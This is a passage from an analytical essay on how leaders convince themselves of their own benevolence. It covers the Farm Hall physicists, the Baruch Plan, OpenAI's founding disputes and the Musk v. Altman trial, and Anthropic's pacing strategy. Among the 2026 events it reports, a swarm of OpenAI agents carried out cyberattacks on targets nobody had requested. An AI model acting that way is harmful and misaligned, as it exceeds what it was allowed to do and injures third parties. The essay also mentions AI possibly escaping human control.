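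After most of the others had gone to bed that night, Erich Bagge contradicted Weizsäcker's claim that even the scientists had thought a bomb impossible. Bagge remembered a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939, a week into the war, where everyone said the work must be done at once. Weizsäcker replied that half of them had been against it. Paul Harteck, who had also been at the meeting, thought a third of those who understood the subject had opposed it. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), Bagge later called it "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed. Bagge said this might be true of Weizsäcker, but not of all of them.

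On 8 August the ten agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work. They wrote that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany, and they left out much of what they had told one another. Max von Laue, the only one of them who had not worked on the project, later called this account the *Lesart* ("version" or "reading").

The account became more flattering as it spread. In the 1950s Bagge and Diebner published an edited version of Bagge's diary that made it seem the group had never thought seriously about building a bomb. In the original, Bagge had complained that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help separate uranium-235. The journalist Robert Jungk interviewed Heisenberg and Weizsäcker and wrote in 1956 that German scientists had conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler and were therefore morally superior to the Americans. Jungk later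 admitted that wishful thinking had misled him. Walker, a historian of the German project, thinks Jungk's book did much to amplify the story.

Historians still disagree about what the German physicists wanted. Goudsmit, the Alsos scientist, thought they had misunderstood the physics and invented a moral excuse. Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg had resisted the Nazis and denied Hitler the bomb. *War on Heisenberg*, in the London Review of Books, accepted Powers's view that the Germans had wanted a reactor, not a weapon. Paul Lawrence Rose thought Heisenberg was morally equivalent to the worst Nazis.

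Walker argues that German officials and scientists believed nobody could build a bomb in time for a war they expected to win quickly, and that the scientists did not conspire to prevent one. In *Eine Waffenschmiede* (2014), he adds that Heisenberg's group worked on reactors and uranium separation knowing that both were paths to a bomb. The physicist Gottstein agrees that cost and time ended the effort, rather than scruples, sabotage or incompetence. He cites a letter of October 1941 in which Heisenberg dismissed the use of atomic energy for large-scale destruction as imagination run wild, except perhaps in the distant future.

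The transcripts cannot settle the dispute. British agents kept only what they thought important, mostly in English translation, and reused the recording discs. Physics Today points out that the ten men said so many different things that a reader can find a quotation to support almost any view of them.

The Farm Hall recordings are good evidence of how a flattering explanation can form. Hahn and Heisenberg may well have felt relieved that they had not built a bomb. Heisenberg said that "at the bottom of my heart" he had been glad to be working on a reactor. A man who remembers being glad can easily conclude that no bomb was built because he was reluctant, even if he would have pursued one given more money and a more promising forecast. This belief is hard to check, because the Germans never had to choose between making a bomb for Hitler and refusing.

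The recordings also bear on whether people flatter themselves mainly for an audience. The physicists apparently thought they were alone, so they were not yet trying to persuade the British. But, as Bernstein and Cassidy observe in their study of the recordings, the physicists would have to explain the failure to themselves, to their countrymen and to their former enemies. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project at the end of the war, feared that Germans would kill them as saboteurs. He also warned his colleagues not to tell an Englishman that they should have tried harder. Weizsäcker's explanation would have been dangerous to give to Germans but useful to give to the Allies. He offered it within hours, which suggests either that he was already preparing for the Allies or that it was the explanation he found easiest to live with.

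### An offer to give the bomb away

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the group that drew up a plan in March, and Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. They thought inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes, because every country would be tempted to cheat and to suspect others of cheating. They proposed that an international authority own or control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. The authority would spread these plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have clear warning and plants of their own.

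Once this design was working, nobody would have to trust anybody's intentions. The difficulty was the transition, during which America would keep its bombs while handing over its knowledge and plants in stages.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. In his version of 14 June 1946, countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an effective system of control was in place. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls. He refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none,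 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

The Baruch Plan might have failed on any terms. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreigners own Soviet mines and factories. The Americans had good reason not to disarm first and rely on a Soviet promise. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm themselves.

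The plan asked the Soviet Union to go without atomic weapons and accept inspection while its main rival kept its own bombs and had a large say in when to give them up. Americans who thought their country could be trusted with the bomb in the meantime found this reasonable. It is hard to imagine Congress accepting the same terms from a Soviet Union that had built the bomb first. In July 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

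The offer still counts somewhat in America's favour. Few states have proposed to put their most powerful weapon under international control while they alone possessed it, and the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer anyone. But it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and its public wanted the soldiers home, so it is hard to say how much of this was restraint. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

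## OpenAI and the fear of someone else's AGI

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk and suggested starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds startups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Their project became OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of the *frontier AI companies*, which train the most capable AI models of their time.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024. The lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails and texts, and parts of one founder's private journal. Few groups have left such a full record of what they thought of themselves before they had power. But both sides chose what to publish or quote, and although the journal had no intended reader, most of the messages went to people whose money or help the writer wanted.

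### The founding emails

In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This selection reasoning rests on two claims, that someone will build AGI and that Google should not build it first. Altman argued for neither, and Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

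A month later Altman proposed a way to govern the project. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman wrote in the same message that a "distributed version of the future" seemed safest, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman apparently didn't notice that leaving these decisions to five technology entrepreneurs conflicted with wanting a distributed future.

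This was an early plan, and by November Altman had replaced it with a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders.

OpenAI's founders feared Google because it owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that then led the field. Musk testified in 2026 that he had once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived and called him a "speciesist" for objecting, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). In February 2016 Musk wrote to a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". If Page said what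 Musk remembers, Musk had a good reason to worry. But his testimony is one side's memory of a private conversation, which is weaker evidence about a rival than the public record that Frisch and Peierls had of the Nazi government.

OpenAI's founders were more confident in their own goodness than in their chances of success. On the day they announced OpenAI, Musk told the new staff that larger organisations had them outgunned, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". Altman relayed a remark he was hearing from recruits, that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI had not yet done anything that could support these claims. Some of this was a pep talk, and a founder recruiting from Google would have struggled to do so while saying that the two organisations were probably about equally good.

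Openness was supposed to help set OpenAI apart. In January 2016 someone whose name is missing from the published emails warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". The founders were willing to disclose some of this. That March another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine which admitted that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology but did not mention recruitment.

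### The 2017 dispute over control

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough. He, Brockman, Altman and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company and spent six weeks negotiating who would own and run it. OpenAI (2024) has published many of their messages from the negotiations to support its side of the lawsuit. They show that Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to the aide who carried messages among the founders, to own 50 to 60 percent of the shares.

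Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. He would have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen, and he added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose". But he would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Altman's testimony in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), so his partners had only his own prediction that he would give it up.

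On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that this wasn't enough. They accepted that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but feared that he would keep absolute control anyway, "despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed to the negotiation, in which he had said he hated being a chief executive yet insisted on the job so that everyone would know who was in charge. He had also assured them that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on its way to AGI it would matter far more than any individual who left.

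They then applied the argument against Google to OpenAI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared that fear. They therefore objected to any arrangement in which, as they told Musk, "you could become a dictator if you chose to", and pointed out that they could design one that ruled this out. This was a clear statement of the point about constancy, and the two of them made it even though they stood to lose their largest donor.

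In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they could not see why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive. His stated reasons had changed, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the thought of financial returns two or three years away influence them, and had kept quiet about control for fear of losing their partners. They had avoided thinking about what success would mean for the world "because it seemed so hubristic". People who are modest about their chances of gaining great power may make the mistake of putting off asking what they would do with it.

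Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that the power struggle ended with the job going to Altman, whose motives the email had also questioned.

### Brockman's journal

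Brockman had more than one reason for refusing Musk. In September 2017 he wrote in his journal that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". The judge quoted these lines when she sent the case to trial in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

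Wanting a billion dollars gave Brockman a motive, of the kind Kunda described, to find the case against Musk convincing. The fear of dictatorship could still have been both sincere and correct.

An entry from 6 November is harder to interpret. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman writing that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) They also quoted his remark that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the entry and argues that the quotations mislead. On its account, Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment, and never did because he thought it would be deceptive to accept and then convert. The entry also records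 that Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to push Musk out.

The longer version helps Brockman because it shows him trying not to lie. But it also contains the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out" and his prediction that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

Brockman sounded different in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk hoping to keep him involved. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote, and to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, because their duty should be to humanity. Musk had made a similar point the previous September. According to notes from a call about moving away from the nonprofit, he said that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Both men may have been sincere, but they also knew that a good reputation was valuable to a laboratory that paid less than Google.

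In that email Brockman also wrote that OpenAI "uniquely" was on a path to solving safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. It had not done so by early 2021, and methods for keeping AI systems under control are still imperfect at the end of 2026. He overrated the group's judgement, or at least its ability, on the subject that supposedly set OpenAI apart from its rivals. He may not have fully believed the forecast, since he was writing to a donor who was losing interest.

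Brockman was harder on himself in his journal than in his emails, as Trivers's theory would predict. But one man's papers are weak evidence, particularly when Musk's lawyers had searched the journal for the passages that made Brockman look worst.

### The for-profit arm and the board that fired Altman

Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 after telling the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said he would pursue AI at Tesla instead. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering without a dramatic change at 0 percent, "Not 1%".

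In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and was governed by the nonprofit's board. In a draft text to Musk, Altman later described this as the only way he had seen to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He pointed out that the board could cancel everyone's shares if safety required it. On paper this was a strong outside check, one that the people running the company could not remove by themselves.

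By 2022, competition had changed OpenAI's reasons for openness. On 1 October, Altman told the board in an email from the trial, reproduced by Willison (2026), that he wanted to release a small model that anyone could run at home before a rival did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Seven years earlier, the founders had presented sharing AI as a way to prevent a few people from controlling it. Altman did not argue in this passage that having fewer competitors would make the race safer, though a defender could.

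The board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, by then a director, had been thinking about removing him for at least a year. At the board's request, he had prepared a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Another director, Helen Toner, testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and "his resistance of board oversight".

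Altman was back five days later. Employees protested, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him, Brockman and others. The board could legally dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make anyone stay and work for his successor. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return and later explained that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

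Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk in 2017 that the freedom to leave would not protect anyone from a powerful chief executive. They were half right. The threat to leave proved very powerful, but the staff used it to support the chief executive.

The directors may have been wrong about Altman. The employees worked with him every day and may have judged him better, though many of them presumably also stood to lose money if the company failed. While Altman was out, the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. They had lost faith in one ruler and were looking for a better one, which is the approach Popper had warned against.

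### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI finished reorganising as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its nonprofit received a 26 percent stake. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion then and about $200 billion by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*.

Whether the nonprofit still governs the company is in dispute. OpenAI describes the nonprofit as "controlling", and its lawyer William Savitt promised jurors evidence that it "remains in control", as Michigan Public (2026) reported on the trial's first day. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, cites an analysis that found the nonprofit's board had lost sole control of the for-profit arm. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the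 Picassos.

A foundation with $200 billion could do an enormous amount of good, and Musk's $38 million in donations would never have produced one. But the founders created the nonprofit so that it could tell the people building AGI to stop. The foundation's wealth consists largely of shares in the company it is supposed to restrain, so ordering a halt would probably destroy much of that wealth.

### Musk v. Altman

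The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. He wanted them removed, the restructuring undone, and up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit.

Altman testified that OpenAI was founded partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like it might pass to his children. Altman also said Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that others could not yet see were wise. When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so."

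According to Newsday (2026), Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in the company. He explained the journal entry about $1 billion by saying that at that level he would have felt "good" and stopped caring which option paid more. Molo asked why, in that case, he hadn't given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built its value through "blood, sweat and tears". Molo kept asking, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". Greed explains Altman's conduct less well, since he says he has no direct stake in the company, only an indirect one through Y Combinator.

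Musk was an awkward defender of the nonprofit. In November 2015 he had written that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably be better, and he had run a for-profit competitor, xAI, since 2023. Asked why xAI wasn't a charity, he said that for-profit companies "can be socially beneficial". OpenAI made much the same argument in its defence. When Musk's lawyers wanted an expert to testify that AI might cause human extinction, Gonzalez Rogers called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field.

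On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. As Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains, the jury never considered whether anyone had broken a charitable trust. Savitt insisted that the finding was "a substantive one", because it meant Musk had saved up his complaint to use against a competitor. That may be true of Musk, but the finding did not settle whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk said he would appeal.

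Even a full verdict would have settled only whether people broke a legal duty to a charity. A court can't decide the broader question the founders raised in 2015, which was whether they would be safer guardians of AGI than Google.

### Five companies and one argument

DeepMind started in 2010, followed by OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021, xAI in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded, in 2024. Each later group may have decided that it couldn't trust the previous one and should build AGI itself.

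The evidence for this motive is strongest for OpenAI, because Altman wrote the argument down. The motive can't apply to DeepMind, which had no earlier AGI company of comparable standing to distrust. According to VandeHei (2026) in *How to think about the AI gods*, a summary of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, deeply distrusts Altman. Musk says that OpenAI betrayed its mission, but he had also wanted to run an AI company since 2017 and had failed to gain control of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. That explains why he wanted Altman out, but only suggests why he later started his own company.

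New industries also produce breakaway companies whose founders don't claim to be more virtuous. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, for example, left the chipmaker Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. Talented people leave because they want more money or freedom, or dislike the boss. The AI companies are unusual because some of their founders gave a moral reason for joining a race they considered dangerous.

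OpenAI's founding also did not take Google out of the race to build AGI. Google is still one of the leading developers, so the newcomers added to the number of competitors. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of such a race, adding a third team raised the risk of disaster from zero to 33 percent. On the same assumptions, the risk with five teams would be 60 percent, though the model is a poor guide to the size of the real risk.

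Hassabis would probably agree. According to Roose, as relayed by VandeHei, Hassabis had expected a laboratory governed by scientists and world leaders to develop AI and show it to the public only after it had solved the big problems. He is now in "a race he didn't want". In 2016, Musk saw a single laboratory of that kind inside Google as the danger.

### The founders' defence

OpenAI's founders have a better defence than most groups in their position. They named the danger of one-man control before they had anything to control, and they refused such control even when it came with money they badly needed. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had supplied about 70 percent of the cash. Sutskever and Brockman had been willing to give up their shares and make themselves "easily firable" to keep working with him, but they still turned down his terms. Rather than rely on their own goodness,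 the founders put a nonprofit board above the company, and that board did dismiss the chief executive. Competition between several companies also serves the founders' original aim by making it harder for any one person to end up in charge of AGI.

Most of this deserves credit, above all the email of September 2017. But the founders were refusing to give Musk control, which each of them had his own reasons to dislike. Restraining themselves was harder. When the board turned on Altman in 2023, the company's staff and its main investor, Microsoft, stood by him. Microsoft offered to hire him and others, including Brockman, who had warned about a leader nobody could remove. The founders were right about that danger, but they acted on it most firmly against Musk, who was already on his way out.

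Altman still warns about concentrated power. In an August 2026 interview, he said that AI might end up controlled by a handful of companies or people, and that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". He thought fear of AI could itself lead to such concentration, because some people are so worried about the risks that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes this as a dig at Amodei.

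It is a good description of how sincere people talk themselves into taking power. It also fits Altman, who wrote to Musk in 2015 that AI was coming anyway and that someone other than Google should get there first. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that a month after the interview, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that AI might escape human control and that companies should pace its development, and suggested that the leading ones were discussing joint action. Such an agreement might well make the race safer, but it would also leave the decision, at least at first, with the heads of a handful of companies.

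## Anthropic and leaders who name the danger themselves

Dario Amodei, the apparent target of Altman's remark about people who want to protect the world, is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has published warnings about concentrated power, including the power of companies like his. If knowing about a danger were enough to avoid it, Anthropic's leaders should be less prone than most powerful people to overrate their own benevolence.

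### The Race to the Top

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mention personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how one more competitor was supposed to make the world safer. He thinks the danger from AI depends on how people build it. A careful company can publish its safety methods for others to copy. Its good practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices. It can also tell the public about the risks in detail, which helps outsiders oversee the whole industry. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them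 to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Dario Amodei denies that Anthropic's plan is to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. This makes Anthropic's position more defensible than plain selection reasoning, because a company can set an example without ending up in control. But Amodei also thinks the leading company has the most influence, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

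Anthropic's existence may therefore lower the risk of disaster through its example and raise it by adding competition. If its example lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points and the added competition raises it by 3, the chance falls by 2 points overall. If the figures are reversed, it rises by 2. Anthropic's staff would see much the same things in either case, including careful colleagues, expensive safeguards and rivals copying some of those safeguards.

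Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, doubts that the bargain is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, towards better practices and towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks even the practices Anthropic aims for are badly inadequate. He likes the recruiting story, but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in.

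Other people often turn Amodei's argument back into selection reasoning. *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men* (Leslie, 2026) discusses a New York Times piece for which Jasmine Sun interviewed current and former Anthropic employees. Sun found that Anthropic's strategy assumes someone will build superintelligence whatever the company does, and that whoever builds it will have enormous power. Leslie sums up Anthropic's answer to who that should be as "it has to be us".

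Roger Dearnaley gave a numerical version of a similar defence in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks things have about an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 percent chance in anyone else's. Even with those odds, competing helps only if the company's chance of displacing a rival is high enough to outweigh the risk it adds to the race. The company is also badly placed to estimate the 20-point gap.

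Amodei does use selection reasoning about countries. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he can point to the Chinese government's use of AI to surveil and repress the Uyghurs. That is public evidence about a rival, like the evidence Frisch and Peierls had about Germany. But it supports democracies in general having a lead, and gives no reason to prefer Anthropic to Google.

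Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from 2024 to 2026, thinks the company's belief that it was better than its competitors gradually changed it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that Anthropic's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh recounts that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

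A defender can say that Anthropic learned from experience. In 2022 Amodei held back the release of Claude on safety grounds, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. After that, he could reasonably conclude that holding back reduced Anthropic's influence without slowing anyone else. But an ambitious leader would have made the same change of strategy, so even Amodei may find it hard to tell whether experience or ambition persuaded him.

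### Warnings about companies like his own

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranked by severity the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI and then undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies came next, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. These companies have the data centres and the expertise, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Amodei doubted that ordinary corporate governance, designed to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could control them. He suggested that they publicly promise not to do things such as stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

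The next month he told a podcast host that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how power had become concentrated in his industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. He also saw "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading such companies. This is modest, since he does not claim to have earned his position by being good. But Amodei and his colleagues chose to leave OpenAI, raise money and build models at the frontier. They may not have foreseen how much power this would bring, just as Trivers did not notice his real destination until he was nearly there.

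Both warnings apply to Anthropic only as one AI company among several. Someone can sincerely believe that AI companies are dangerous and that his own is the least dangerous, and the warning then gives him another reason to compete. The bias blind spot makes it easy for him to believe that his company is the exception.

Amodei had to answer criticism of Anthropic itself when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from the company in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly", Coxon wrote in a note reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Nate Soares, who in 2022 had vouched for the researchers likely to build AGI, describes Amodei's response in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his screen name, So8res (2026). When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed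 AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, changed the subject and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately.

Soares is a critic who chooses his examples, and one interview answer is weak evidence. But if his account is fair, Amodei took a complaint about his own company and another to be only about the other company.

### Restraint and growth in 2026

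That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic rather than using this one to argue that the company was safer, and he wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and asked governments to help companies coordinate a slowdown.

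On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to make the model safer and to protect its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

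The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make little difference to when AI becomes dangerous. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as 2 to 3 days, though Lifland suspects the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the pretraining delay.

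Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic gives up roughly six weeks if its rivals keep going, while everyone else gains two or three days, about 6 percent of that. A company that judges its benevolence by its sacrifices may therefore greatly overestimate how much good those sacrifices do.

Anthropic may also be giving up less than six weeks' lead. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). If so, Anthropic's main rival paused first and was not copying Anthropic's delay.

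A less conspicuous promise might achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making later ones more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout AI's rapid improvement, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He wants much more than this, including an immediate pause in AI research while the United States seeks a deal with China, so he is not a neutral judge of how much is enough.

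According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it fails to control their risks. Amodei now writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. But outsiders could have compared the old pledge with what Anthropic did, while they have no way to check when its leaders have changed their minds about whether safe AI is possible.

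Eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. At the close that day, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan. It had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading.

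Greed does not explain this very well. Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Sun found that employees who were about to become very rich were not excited by the prospect. But giving away money is different from giving up control of the company. The offering is also weak evidence about motives, because a sincere company and an ambitious one would both have raised money for the computing power needed to stay at the frontier. It does make restraint more expensive, since a long pause would now lose money for many outside shareholders who never signed up to Anthropic's mission.

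### A record judged by its author

In his November essay, Amodei admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes but concludes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". As evidence, he links to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation who had published nine complaints about the company. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weakened commitment to slow down or stop, a draft bill for Congress that would have overridden parts of state AI law, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that some items were mistakes and described others as ordinary business. He answered with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's list. Anthropic had supported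 a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, built strict safeguards against biological weapons, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US Department of War.

The man who judged Anthropic's record was therefore also responsible for it. To his credit, he argued the case in public and thanked Calvin for the scrutiny, adding that something would be wrong if people did not harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size almost every day. Mowshowitz agrees that the actions were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. METR, an outside evaluation group, has reviewed Anthropic's claim that its current models pose little risk, but that claim is much narrower than the one about the strategy.

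The two lists also compare Anthropic with a better or worse version of itself. To validate the strategy, Amodei would have to compare the world as it is with one where the founders did something else. They might have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution, advised governments, or tested other companies' models. With one fewer leading competitor, the field might have moved more slowly, or OpenAI might have had less reason to be careful. Nobody can observe that world, so although the record is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for its principles, it can't show that the world is safer because Anthropic exists.

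Someone outside the company could gather partial evidence by listing the safety practices that rivals adopted after Anthropic did, and the occasions when an Anthropic release made rivals hurry. Without that list, the Race to the Top is still mainly an attractive theory about how other companies will behave. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that people who don't build AI every day fail to realise how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. He was criticising predictions that AI systems will inevitably seek power, but the same caution applies to the Race to the Top.

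### What sincerity can settle

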